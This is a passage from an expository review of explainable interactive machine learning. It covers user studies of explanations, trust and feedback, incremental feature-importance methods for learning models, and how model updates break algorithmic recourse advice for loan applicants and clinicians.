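EluciDebug increased participants' understanding of the system by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people with a conventional learning system. But the conventional system lacked both explanations and a way to adjust words, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

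### Judging whether the model has learned

A teacher also has to decide when to stop. Teso and Kersting, who proposed the correction method CAIPI, gave a questionnaire about this to 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep-learning course. The students watched a model learn from someone else's labels to recognise three-by-three-pixel black-and-white images in which both top corners were white.

The students saw three sessions of five rounds each. The images, predictions and labels were the same in every session, and the model was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The first session had no explanations. The second highlighted the model's two most important pixels, which were the top corners from the fourth round on. In the third, the highlighted pixels never settled on the corners. The table shows the percentage of students who answered yes to each question.

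| | No explanations | Explanations reach the rule | Explanations miss the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 65 | 76 | 29 |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35 | 65 | 12 |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82 | 71 | 41 |

Only the explanations differed between the sessions, so they clearly affected the students' answers, although 12% of this group is just two people. The students were right to doubt a model that kept highlighting the wrong pixels. Their readiness to believe the good explanations is more worrying, because it suggests that many users would think a model was fixed when a penalty had only improved its explanation.

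In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had 36 crowd workers teach a model by judging from census records whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The model retrained after every answer. Twelve workers saw only the record, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the record, the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to that prediction. Each worker taught two models, in random order, giving 20 answers to each. The early model had learned from two examples and was barely better than chance. The late model had learned from 200 simulated answers and was about 80% accurate.

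Afterwards, participants rated how much they would trust each model in real use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who saw the charts, trust rose from 2.42 for the early model to 2.99 for the late one. Among people who saw only the records, it fell from 3.14 to 3.00, so they trusted a nearly useless model slightly more than a decent one. Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations help with trust calibration, or matching trust to a model's quality. The two groups trusted the late model about equally, so the benefit came from lowering trust in the early one. People with no experience of AI benefited most, because their trust was very high without explanations.

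Ghai's participants learned from the bad early explanations not to trust the model. This complicates Teso and Kersting's suggestion to show explanations only after some rounds of training. They reason that an untrained model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the teacher's attention to irrelevant details, which is a fair concern.

### Seeing a fault with no way to report it

An explanation that exposes a fault may frustrate someone who can't do anything about it. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 180 crowd workers each (*No Explainability without Accountability*, 2020). Participants imagined sorting their boss's inbox and reviewed 20 emails that a naive Bayes classifier had labelled as hockey or baseball. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or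 corrected the labels, and a third named three words that should count. The researchers didn't update the model during the session, so participants' opinions couldn't reflect any actual improvement.

The first experiment used a poor model, which was trained on 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate. Explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. People who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback therefore had the worst experience. The drop in trust seems appropriate, since the model was wrong about a quarter of the time and often highlighted poor words.

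The second experiment used a model that was trained on 200 emails and was 94.4% accurate. It frustrated people much less, with or without explanations. This time trust depended on the combination of explanations and feedback. People who had to name useful words without seeing which words the model used trusted it less than people who saw no explanations and gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend that designers offer explanations and detailed feedback together, which fits both experiments reasonably well.

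Participants also predicted how the model would now label an email it had previously mislabelled. The table shows the percentage who expected the poor model to get it right.

| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63 | 80 | 90 |
| Explanation | 43 | 86 | 73 |

The people who gave feedback had good reason to be optimistic, because the researchers had told them the model would use it. But 53% of those who gave no feedback also expected the mistake to disappear. Of these 60 people, 17 thought the model would learn from its errors by itself, and only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. One participant in the second experiment thought the machine was gaining consciousness.

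Smith-Renner and colleagues suspected that explanations would encourage users to believe that a model corrects itself, since a person who can explain a mistake usually learns from it. They found no such effect. The misconception could still matter in an adaptive model, because users who hold it have less reason to report the errors they see.

After the experiments, the researchers applied each participant's feedback to the model. Corrected labels raised the poor model's average accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. The good model gained only 0.7 points from the labels and 1.4 from the words. Seeing explanations made almost no difference to how useful a person's feedback was. Ghai and colleagues likewise found that explanations made no significant difference to how much their models improved. Their early model gained 11.8 points from people who saw charts and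 13.7 from people who saw only records.

This makes it more likely that EluciDebug's advantage came largely from letting users adjust words. But neither experiment tested the full exchange Kulesza and colleagues had in mind, because Smith-Renner's participants never saw how an explanation changed after their feedback, and Ghai's model learned only from labels, not from what people wrote about the charts.

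### Whether giving feedback lowers trust

Smith-Renner and colleagues found that giving feedback increased trust in a poor model, but Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that it reduced trust. They showed 153 crowd workers 90 photographs with boxes around faces supposedly detected by an AI system. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves and made 18 of the 90 results wrong. Some participants only said whether each result was correct. Others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing that the system learned from this between rounds. Depending on the group, accuracy over the three rounds rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

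The people who corrected boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less, even when it improved. They noticed the improvement, since participants in general could tell whether the system was getting better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to remember because fixing one takes more time than approving a correct result. They also say people may have found the work a nuisance.

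Their follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), reports three further experiments and weakens the finding. The first, with 107 people, kept the face detector at 80% accuracy and tested the effect of correcting boxes separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. The belief made no difference. The abstract reports that correcting boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in the detailed results neither effect was statistically significant. The only difference was that people who corrected boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. The experiment also reused some of the 2020 data, so it isn't an independent replication.

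In the other two experiments, which included explanations, 144 crowd workers and then 94 students reviewed 45 textbook passages that a classifier had assigned to history or computer science. Everyone saw the five words that contributed most to each decision. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the subject and rated the words, and a third also edited the list of words. These differences in feedback did not affect trust or estimates of the classifier's accuracy.

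Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the tasks are. Whether a box contains a face has a clear answer, but people can reasonably disagree about the five most relevant words, so editing the list may feel like shaping the model instead of correcting its mistakes. This is plausible, but the face detector also offered no explanations, which could account for the contrast just as well. An experiment that varied subjectivity and explanations separately would help to settle the question.

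In the text experiments, all three groups also thought the classifier became more accurate from round to round, although it stayed at 80% throughout. Editing words can't be the cause, because the people who gave no feedback thought so too. The students also rated the model's words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. The order of the passages varied between students, so easier passages at the end can't explain this. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people were adjusting their own ideas to fit the system's reasoning. If so, a teacher can come to agree with a model that hasn't learned anything.

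### Anchoring, workload and the corrections people want to make

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen. Ghai and colleagues looked for it by comparing people who saw only the model's prediction with people who also saw the chart explaining it. The chart was associated with more accurate labels among participants who had done well in practice trials, but less accurate labels among those who had done badly, because they more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. These subgroups were tiny, since each condition had only twelve people, and the inaccurate labels didn't measurably harm the model.

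Active learning probably makes people more open to such influence, because it picks cases the model is uncertain about. These tend to be hard for people too, and people who are unsure have little reason to overrule a chart. When participants taught the late model, only 54% to 59% of their labels were correct, depending on the condition, little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

The words people suggested to Smith-Renner's classifiers may show a similar influence. With the poor model, 28% of the words from people who saw explanations were words the model already relied on, compared with 21% from people who didn't. With the good model, the figures were 52% and 40%. Some of this repetition is sensible, since the words a good model relies on are often the right ones. But people may have suggested some words only because the explanations showed them, in which case the model was getting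 its own output back as feedback.

Checking explanations also takes effort. On a five-point scale, Ghai's participants rated the mental workload of teaching the early model at 2.08 with records alone and 3.00 with predictions and charts. The ratings for the late model were 2.25 and 3.14. The increase was clear only among people with some experience of AI, perhaps because they examined the charts more carefully. People who said they disliked effortful thinking were less satisfied when they had charts to read.

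Participants who saw charts left 258 comments on them. Almost half were too vague to use. Of the rest, 81 asked to change how much a feature counted, for instance to make marital status matter somewhat less. Only 28 asked to remove a feature, reverse its direction or add a new one. CAIPI lets users object only that a feature is irrelevant, so it could not use the most common request. EluciDebug, which lets users adjust weights, comes closer to what these participants wanted.

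The charts broadened the feedback. People who saw only predictions mostly commented on occupation, while people who saw charts noticed other features, including race and gender, when the model used them in unexpected ways.

### How a model's mistake could return as a label

Anchoring might last only as long as the explanation is on the screen. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) looked for more lasting changes in people's beliefs about the world. In one study, 607 laypeople played investment games, making a series of decisions about economic transactions. In the other, 153 property professionals estimated the listing prices of real German apartments. Participants worked alone, with an AI system's predictions, or with both predictions and feature attributions, which came from LIME in the investment games and SHAP in the property study.

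A prediction alone can replace a person's own estimate, but adding an attribution lets them compare the model's reasoning with their own. An estate agent who sees how much a balcony adds to the predicted price can revise their own estimate of what a balcony is worth. To detect such revisions, Bauer and colleagues measured both participants' decisions and their beliefs about how features relate to outcomes.

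Explanations changed how people weighed the information in front of them and what they believed afterwards. People carried these new beliefs into related decisions that did not involve the AI system. Bauer and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary loan officer who learns that a credit model relies on how people charge their phones, and begins to judge his daughter's new boyfriend by how he charges his.

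The changes were also uneven because they followed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already thinks. Misconceptions could therefore survive the explanations and even accumulate. This means experts may fail to catch a model's errors, since an expert who shares a misconception with the model is likely to become more sure of it.

Suppose an estate agent correctly believes that a balcony adds €10,000 to an apartment's price, while a model puts it at €20,000. The agent sees the explanation, assumes that the model has captured something the agent missed, and raises their own estimate to €15,000. The agent then prices a batch of apartments, and the developers retrain the model on those prices alone. The new model also values a balcony at €15,000. Its next explanation matches the agent's belief, so the agent sees nothing to correct, and both estimates remain €5,000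 too high. If the agent had priced the apartments before seeing the explanation, the retrained model would have valued a balcony at €10,000.

No experiment here followed this whole chain. Bauer and colleagues measured how explanations affected people's beliefs, but didn't retrain a model on their participants' estimates. Ghai and colleagues measured how explanations affected people's labels and retrained their model, but they didn't check whether beliefs had changed, and 20 labels per model may be too few for any damage to show. The claim that altered beliefs return to the model as labels is therefore an inference, and the claim that the error grows or persists over many updates is more speculative.

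The inference is strong enough to justify the simple precaution of collecting the user's label before showing the model's prediction and explanation, and then asking the user to correct the model's reasons. Knowledgeable users would lose any help the explanation gives them in choosing a label, but their labels would be independent of the model's reasoning, at least until they had seen enough explanations to absorb it.

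## Keeping explanations valid while the model changes

An explanation of one version of a model may be wrong about the next. Suppose the lender that refused an applicant with income 5 and account age 4 retrains its model on a year of new repayment records. The weight on income falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the weight on account age rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The lender still approves scores of at least 5, and the average applicant still has 5 for both features.

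| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Contribution of income | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution of account age | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Income needed for approval | 5.67 | 6.5 |
| Score after raising income to 5.67 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The contribution of account age moves from −0.4 to −0.6, so the old attribution still identifies the right feature but understates its contribution. The lender's advice, however, no longer works. An applicant who spent the year raising income to 5.67, as advised, now scores 0.4 × 5.67 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.67 and is refused again. The lender can quickly recompute the attribution, but the applicant has already spent a year following the old advice.

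### Updating importance scores case by case

A lender that retrains its model once a year can recompute its explanations each time, but this is impractical for a model that learns from every case as it arrives. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) introduces a running estimate of how much such a model relies on each feature overall. It builds on permutation feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values among all the cases in a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. A large rise means that the model relies heavily on that feature.

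The incremental version needs only a small store of past cases. For each feature, it works like this:

1. A new case arrives with its correct answer, and the model makes a prediction.
2. The software draws an earlier case from the store, copies its value for the feature into the new case, and asks the model for a second prediction.
3. The software subtracts the error of the first prediction from the error of the second. The result, λ_t, is the rise in loss.
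4. It blends this rise into a running average, φ_t = (1 − α) φ_{t−1} + α λ_t, where α is a number between 0 and 1.
5. The new case replaces a randomly chosen case in the store, and the model trains on the new case.

Suppose a model gives a borrower a 0.8 probability of repaying, and the borrower repays, so the error is 0.2. Replacing the borrower's income with another borrower's lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the error by 0.3, to 0.5. If the running importance of income was 0.1 and α is 0.01, the new value is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.102. A single case changes the average only slightly, which is sensible because one random replacement can produce almost any result.

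Randomly replacing stored cases with new ones gradually removes the old ones. Fumagalli and colleagues showed why this matters by swapping the most important feature in a stream of electricity-price data with a random one. When the software drew replacement values evenly from the whole history, the importance scores became inaccurate because it gave the model combinations of values that no longer occurred. Scores based on recent cases stayed close to those from a full recalculation.

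The scores from iPFI rank the features, but their sizes are hard to interpret. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with an incremental version of SAGE, which applies the game theory behind SHAP to a model's error. For each new case, iSAGE puts the features in a random order and starts from the model's average prediction. It then reveals the case's real values one at a time, fills in the rest from stored cases, and credits each feature with the fall in error when its value appears. It smooths these credits with the same formula as iPFI. The credits add up to the model's total improvement over always predicting the average, so a score of 0.1 means that the feature accounts for a 0.1 reduction in error.

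iSAGE's scores also depend on how it fills in the missing values. In one artificial dataset, applicants who earn more than 75,000 receive no commission, so salary and commission carry overlapping information. When Muschalik and colleagues filled in values from any recent case, commission looked important. When they used only values that fitted the features already revealed, commission got almost no credit. The model was the same both times, so a team that changed this setting between versions could wrongly conclude from the new scores that the model had changed.

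### Noise and lag

The smoothing rate α determines how quickly older cases lose weight in the average. Fumagalli and colleagues relate it to a window of N recent cases by α = 2/(N + 1), so 0.01 corresponds to 199 cases and 0.001 to 1,999. A higher rate makes the average follow changes sooner but fluctuate more.

Suppose a feature's true importance jumps from 0 to 1, and each measurement of it has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. After k cases, the estimate's expected value is 1 − (1 − α)^k. The noise left in the average has a standard deviation of √(α/(2 − α)).

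| α | Cases until halfway to the new value | Cases until 90% of the way | Remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,302 | 0.022 |

Reducing the noise by about two thirds makes the estimate ten times slower. Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable and advise choosing one for each task. At 0.001, a lender that receives 50 repayment results a day would need two weeks to register half of a change. In practice it would wait much longer, because both methods need the correct answer for each case, and a lender may not learn for years whether a borrower repays.

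The theoretical guarantee is also weakest just after a large update, when people need it most. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the bias in the average shrinks towards zero if the model doesn't change. When the model does change, they could prove only that the bias stays below a limit that grows with the amount of change.

Still, the tests on drifting streams are encouraging. Fumagalli and colleagues generated 20,000 cases and switched the rule that determined the answers halfway through, from one that used salary and age to one that used education and age. The iPFI scores changed soon after the switch and stayed close to those from full recalculations. In the electricity data, one price feature has no values for roughly the first 20,000 records. Once values appeared, both iPFI and iSAGE showed that the model was starting to use them, a change that was not visible in its accuracy.

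Muschalik and colleagues also built streams with known correct scores by switching between previously trained models. They compared iSAGE with recalculating SAGE over the latest 1,000 cases. When switches were frequent, iSAGE had a mean squared error of 0.038, compared with 0.420 for the recalculation, which used 20 times as many model evaluations. When switches were rare, the errors were 0.013 and 0.078. The recalculation sometimes reached the new values sooner, but it did badly during the transition because it gave outdated cases full weight. Switching between finished models is simpler than continuous learning, so the errors may be different for a model that changes with every case.

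Muschalik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how people use these constantly changing scores. A developer could plausibly use them as an alarm. In one simulation of a water network, the iSAGE scores made it easy to identify a faulty sensor. But the scores describe the model's overall behaviour, so a refused applicant can't learn from them why the same application now gets a different answer.

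### Describing the difference between two versions

The simplest way to explain an update to one person is to subtract the old attributions from the new ones. *Delta-Audit* (2025) does this for each feature:

Δφ(x) = φ_new(x) − φ_old(x)

For the refused applicant, the difference is 0 for income and −0.2 for account age, which correctly explains why the score fell from 4.6 to 4.4. The difference for income is 0 because the applicant's income is exactly average, so it contributes nothing under any weight. The explanation therefore misses the one-third drop in income's weight, which made the advice fail.

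Comparing counterfactuals avoids this problem. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) propose finding the closest counterfactual under each version of the model and reporting how the two differ. If closeness is measured by straight-line distance, the refused applicant's closest counterfactual changes both features. Both models require 0.46 more income, but the account age requirement rises from 0.31 more under the old model to 0.69 more under the new one. The applicant can see that the gap has widened by 0.38 of account age.

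Artelt and colleagues suggest two measures of how much an explanation has changed. One is the distance between the two recommended changes, which is 0.38 here. The other is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.92 here and would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction. The cosine ignores the size of the changes, so it identifies people who now need to change different features, rather than the same features by a little more. For linear models, the researchers proved that this cosine equals the cosine of the angle between the old and new weights, so comparing two counterfactuals can show how far the model's weights have rotated.

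They recommend making these comparisons even where both versions give the same answer, because a small update may reverse few decisions while changing the reasons for many. The comparisons are meant to let a person approve or reject the update. In their example, a bank fine-tunes its model and finds that it now accepts an application that would be refused under the bank's unchanged risk guidelines. They also propose constraining the update so that chosen explanations stay the same. That would help with reasons the bank is sure about, but it could also preserve a mistake that the new data would have corrected.

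Logical rules allow broader questions than one applicant's case. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, present a tool that turns a decision tree into sets of linear inequalities and lets users query them. In their comparison of 17 explanation methods, it is the only one that handles explanations over time and across several models. The lender's two versions are simple enough to write as one inequality each:

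old: 0.6 × income + 0.4 × account age ≥ 5

new: 0.4 × income + 0.6 × account age ≥ 5

A user could ask which applicants with an account age of 7 the old model refused and the new one approves. The answer is those with an income of at least 2 but below 3.67. A user could also ask what income would satisfy both versions at an account age of 4, and the answer is 6.5. Querying a neural network this way requires first fitting a decision tree that imitates it. The answers are only as accurate as the imitation, and the trees fitted to two networks may differ in places where the networks agree.

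Large language models have far too many rules, if they have any, for such a comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes differences in behaviour in plain language. The researchers compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview release. They asked a language model to describe the differences, and separately compared features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break text representations into simpler parts. Both methods found differences that Google hadn't documented. The preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. These differences are useful to know about before an upgrade, but the methods don't explain what caused them.

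The training data may partly explain why a model's forecasts change. In *Challenges of Explainability in Continual Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Besnard, Doumard and colleagues (2026) tracked which stored measurements their groundwater models reused at each update. Choosing the examples with the largest errors concentrated training on difficult periods, while choosing those with the smallest errors led to repeated training on the same easy ones. This record shows what the models trained on, but the researchers didn't test whether the chosen examples accounted for any particular change in a forecast, and their detailed analysis covered only one measuring station.

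### Explanations whose units stay the same

Two versions of a model are easier to compare if their explanations use the same terms. Feature names usually stay the same after an update, but the concepts inside a neural network can change their meaning. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by defining the concepts with a fixed decision tree.

One method trains a small decision tree on early data and freezes it. Each leaf of the tree is a rule, for example that a patient is over 60 and has high blood pressure. A neural network then learns to predict which rule a patient meets, and a final layer converts the predicted probabilities into a risk or diagnosis. The method uses a network to assign rules because the tree's hard thresholds work poorly when the data shift. At each update, the network and the final layer train on new cases mixed with stored old ones, a practice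 called replay. The tree does not change, so each rule keeps the same definition in every version of the model.

Cho and colleagues tested this on intensive care records from 2001 to 2012, divided into four periods. The models predicted deaths in hospital and were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Their model scored 0.82 on the current period and 0.78 on earlier ones. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many trees, scored 0.81 and 0.76 with the same replay. These differences are within the margin of error, so the fixed concepts had no clear effect on accuracy.

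Freezing the tree seems to matter, because AUROC on earlier heart-disease data fell from 0.80 to 0.73 when the researchers rebuilt the tree at each update. Replaying stored cases matters even more. Without them, the model's AUROC on earlier intensive-care periods was only 0.57, compared with 0.72 for XGBoost, also without stored cases. Stable concepts evidently don't stop a model from forgetting, which would be a serious problem for a hospital that can't keep old records for privacy reasons.

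The explanations can also be false for an individual patient. The network's top rule matched the rule the patient actually met in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the data. In the rest, the explanation gave a rule that didn't apply. A doctor can check for this by comparing the rule with the measurements in the patient's record. But this won't show how much risk the model attaches to the rule, which may increase when the final layer is updated.

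A frozen tree can also be too crude. The heart-disease data had only 180 training cases and every leaf needed at least 50, so the tree could have at most three rules. Medical practice may change and make the rules outdated. Cho and colleagues haven't tested the explanations with clinicians, so it is uncertain whether stable rules would reduce the confusion that updates can cause.

### How often advice fails

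Recourse has to be valid when people act on it, not just when it is given, and that can be long afterwards. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often retraining makes it fail. They trained a model on one dataset and generated advice for everyone it turned down. They then trained a second model of the same type on later or corrected data and counted how many of those people it would still turn down after they had followed the advice.

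The table shows the percentage of advice that failed in two of the comparisons. One used bail records from 1978 and 1980, and the other used German credit data before and after coding errors were corrected. "Closest" is the method of Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. The "Actionable" method recommends only feature values found in the data.

| Model | Bail, closest | Bail, actionable | Credit, closest | Credit, actionable |
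|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3 | 96.6 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Linear support vector machine | 100 | 3.1 | 0 | 100 |
| Random forest | 0.7 | 0.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Boosted trees | 0.5 | 0 | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Larger neural network | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A safe choice is hard to find. Even the larger neural network, which otherwise looks reliable, had 30.3% of its closest-change advice fail on a third dataset, where the first model was trained on data from students in Jordan and the second on data from students in Kuwait. Advice can also fail when accuracy improves. The logistic regression for bail went from 94% to 95.4% accuracy, while almost all of its advice became useless.

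Methods that look for the smallest change are especially fragile, because they stop as soon as the model's decision becomes favourable. The advice to raise income to 5.67 only just brought the score to 5, so any shift of weight from income to account age was enough to undo it. Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice requiring smaller changes is more likely to fail. If the margins by which people clear the threshold follow an exponential distribution with rate ρ, and the threshold moves against them by δ, the share of advice that fails is 1 − e^(−ρδ). With an average margin of 0.5 (ρ = 2), a shift of 0.5 would cause 63% of the advice to fail.

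*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* describes earlier research in which advice could fail even without new data, after developers retrained a model from different starting weights or with one training example left out.

### Advice for a range of future models

A lender can't know its next model, but it can look for advice that would work under many possible ones. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced a method called ROAR that does this. For an applicant x, it searches for a new position x″ that solves

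minimise over x″: max over δ in Δ of ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

Here Δ is a set of possible changes to the model, M_δ is the model after change δ, and ℓ is large when that model would reject the applicant. The effort of moving from x to x″ is c, and λ sets how much that effort counts. The software alternates between finding the change that would hurt the applicant most and adjusting the advice to work despite that change.

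The lender example shows what this protection costs. Suppose each point of income or account age takes the same effort, and the set contains only the old and new weights. If the applicant adds I points of income and A points of account age, approval by both models requires

0.6 × I + 0.4 × A ≥ 0.4 and 0.4 × I + 0.6 × A ≥ 0.6

Adding the two conditions gives I + A ≥ 1, so any advice that works for both models requires at least one point of change. Raising account age from 4 to 5 is a change of exactly one point and satisfies both conditions. The original advice required 0.67 points, so the safer advice requires 50% more change. It also involves a different feature, which a customer may be able to improve only by waiting.

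Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on German credit data, loans to small businesses in California between 1989 and 2012, and grades from two Portuguese schools. The table shows their results for logistic regression, where cost is the total change in the features.

| | Closest change: cost | Closest change: still valid | ROAR: cost | ROAR: still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, after corrections | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
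| Business loans, later data | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Students, other school | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |

On the credit data, applicants had to change three times as much. On the business loans, ROAR required smaller changes than the closest-change method, so that method evidently hadn't found the closest change. The actionable method required a change of only 1.50 there, but just 16% of its advice stayed valid. Results were mixed for a neural network, which ROAR approximates with LIME. On the credit data, only 78% of ROAR's advice worked for the current model, and 72% for the later one. On the student data, 97% stayed valid, but applicants had to change about twice as much as with the closest-change method.

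Whether an explanation stays valid depends on which model changes the method prepares for. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods against eight kinds of change, including small random changes to the parameters, retraining on resampled data and switching to a different architecture. The parameter changes altered 0.95% of the model's predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for resampling. On a breast-cancer dataset, APΔS, a method designed for small parameter changes, kept 94% of its advice valid under those changes, but only 11% when the same network was retrained from a new random start.

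The most reliable method was RobX, which never fell below 99.4%. It makes slightly altered copies of a recommended position and checks that the current model approves them strongly and consistently. If it doesn't, RobX moves the recommendation towards a real case that the model approves with more confidence. This robustness requires larger changes, and developers can easily require larger ones than they need to. On home-equity loan data, the stricter of two settings required changes 43% larger than the other but was no more robust. All the altered models came from the same original datasets, so the benchmark doesn't show how RobX would perform in a recession.

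*ElliCE* (2026) uses a more natural set of future models, the Rashomon set, which contains every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It approximates this set with an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) in parameter space. A formula gives the least favourable prediction of any model in the ellipsoid, so the method can guarantee that its advice works for all of them. But these models all fit today's data, so the guarantee offers little protection if the relation between income and repayment changes.

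### When following the advice changes the model

In a feedback loop, applicants can cause a model update by following the advice they receive, which robust methods usually don't account for. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree teaches people software engineering, but anyone can use a tool that posts meaningless daily changes to GitHub. If the company recommends more GitHub activity and many applicants use such tools, activity stops indicating skill. The retrained model then no longer relies on it and again rejects the people who followed the advice.

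König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the best retrained model still accepts everyone who followed it successfully under the old model, however many of them are in the new data. They trace failures to features that are effects of the quality the model predicts, like GitHub activity, rather than causes of it, like a degree. They compare ordinary counterfactuals with a method that recommends the least demanding action likely to make the applicant truly qualified, which means acting only on causes.

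In a simulation based on college admissions data, a third of the retraining data came from applicants who had followed advice. Acceptance among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals fell by nearly 80% after retraining. Acceptance among those who had acted on causes didn't change, in this simulation or in any of the five artificial settings. The researchers had deliberately made the effects easier to change than the causes, so the 80% drop is closer to a worst case than a typical result. They also had to assume they knew which features were causes, which a real lender often wouldn't know for sure.

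Even advice to change causes can fail in theory. Suppose a company can't observe how independently people work, and applicants without a degree or GitHub activity tend to be less independent. If it advises all of them to get a degree, those who do will lower the average independence of degree holders, and the degree may no longer count as evidence of skill in the retrained model. In a numerical example, this happens when only a fifth of the new data come from people who followed the advice. The experiments suggest that such failures are uncommon, so recommending changes to causes still seems the better policy.

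### Whether a lender should honour old advice

Robust advice makes the applicant bear the burden of uncertainty that the lender creates. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) object to this and argue that the lender should carry part of the burden when it chooses its next model. In 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets, they found that robust advice steers people towards the circumstances of the majority, which leaves them fewer options and widens disparities between groups.

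A lender usually has several candidate models that are about equally accurate, and it can pick one that keeps more of its earlier advice valid. Suppose the applicant had raised income to 6 instead of the minimum of 5.67. A new model with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 would give a score of 4.8, too low for approval, while one with equal weights would give exactly 5, which is enough. If both predict repayment equally well, the lender can choose equal weights without losing accuracy. At an income of 5.67, however, equal weights would have given only 4.84, so choosing among models works best when the advice includes some margin.

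Sometimes no equally good model will approve an applicant who followed the advice, and the lender has to decide whether to approve the loan anyway. Rawal and colleagues think it is critical that lenders keep their word, because a broken promise harms the applicant and damages the lender's credibility. But the new model may be right. If account age predicts repayment better than income does, the applicant is a worse risk than the lender thought, and a loan the applicant can't repay would hurt them both.

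This objection is a better reason to limit the promise than to break it. The lender chose the advice and the timing of the update, while the applicant could control neither. Someone who has followed the advice will often be close to the new threshold, as with the score of 4.67, so the extra risk may be small. A lender that had to honour its advice would also have a reason to recommend changes that actually improve repayment, since it would bear the losses from any that don't. A fair arrangement might be to honour advice for a stated period, such as a year, unless the applicant's circumstances have worsened in some other way. None of these experiments measured what this would cost a lender, but a lender could estimate the cost before each release by running all its unexpired advice through the new model.

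## How updates affect people who rely on a model

A model update can also mislead people who use the model every day. A doctor or loan officer who has worked with a model for months knows roughly which outputs to accept and which to check, but an update can make that knowledge outdated without any visible sign.

### Two matching patients

Hatherley describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic model and accepts the diagnosis. The developers then update the model, and it gives a completely different diagnosis for a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect. This is update opacity if even an expert who inspects the model can't say why the two versions give different diagnoses.

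Suppose the model diagnosed pneumonia in the first patient and, after the update, heart failure in the second. The doctor could ask for a feature attribution, which might show that breathlessness and swollen ankles counted most towards heart failure. That doesn't settle the disagreement between the two versions, because the old one could probably have produced an equally sensible explanation for pneumonia. The doctor needs to know what changed and whether the change was an improvement. The answer also matters for the first patient, who may be on the wrong treatment.

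An update can raise a model's overall accuracy and still make it worse for some patients. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients, for whom the doctor had learned to trust the model. For an elderly patient, the old version may be the better guide.

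One objection is that human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague why their advice has changed, and that a model's mistakes can affect far more decisions than a person's. He accepts that unexplained changes by people also do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment in healthcare changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful.

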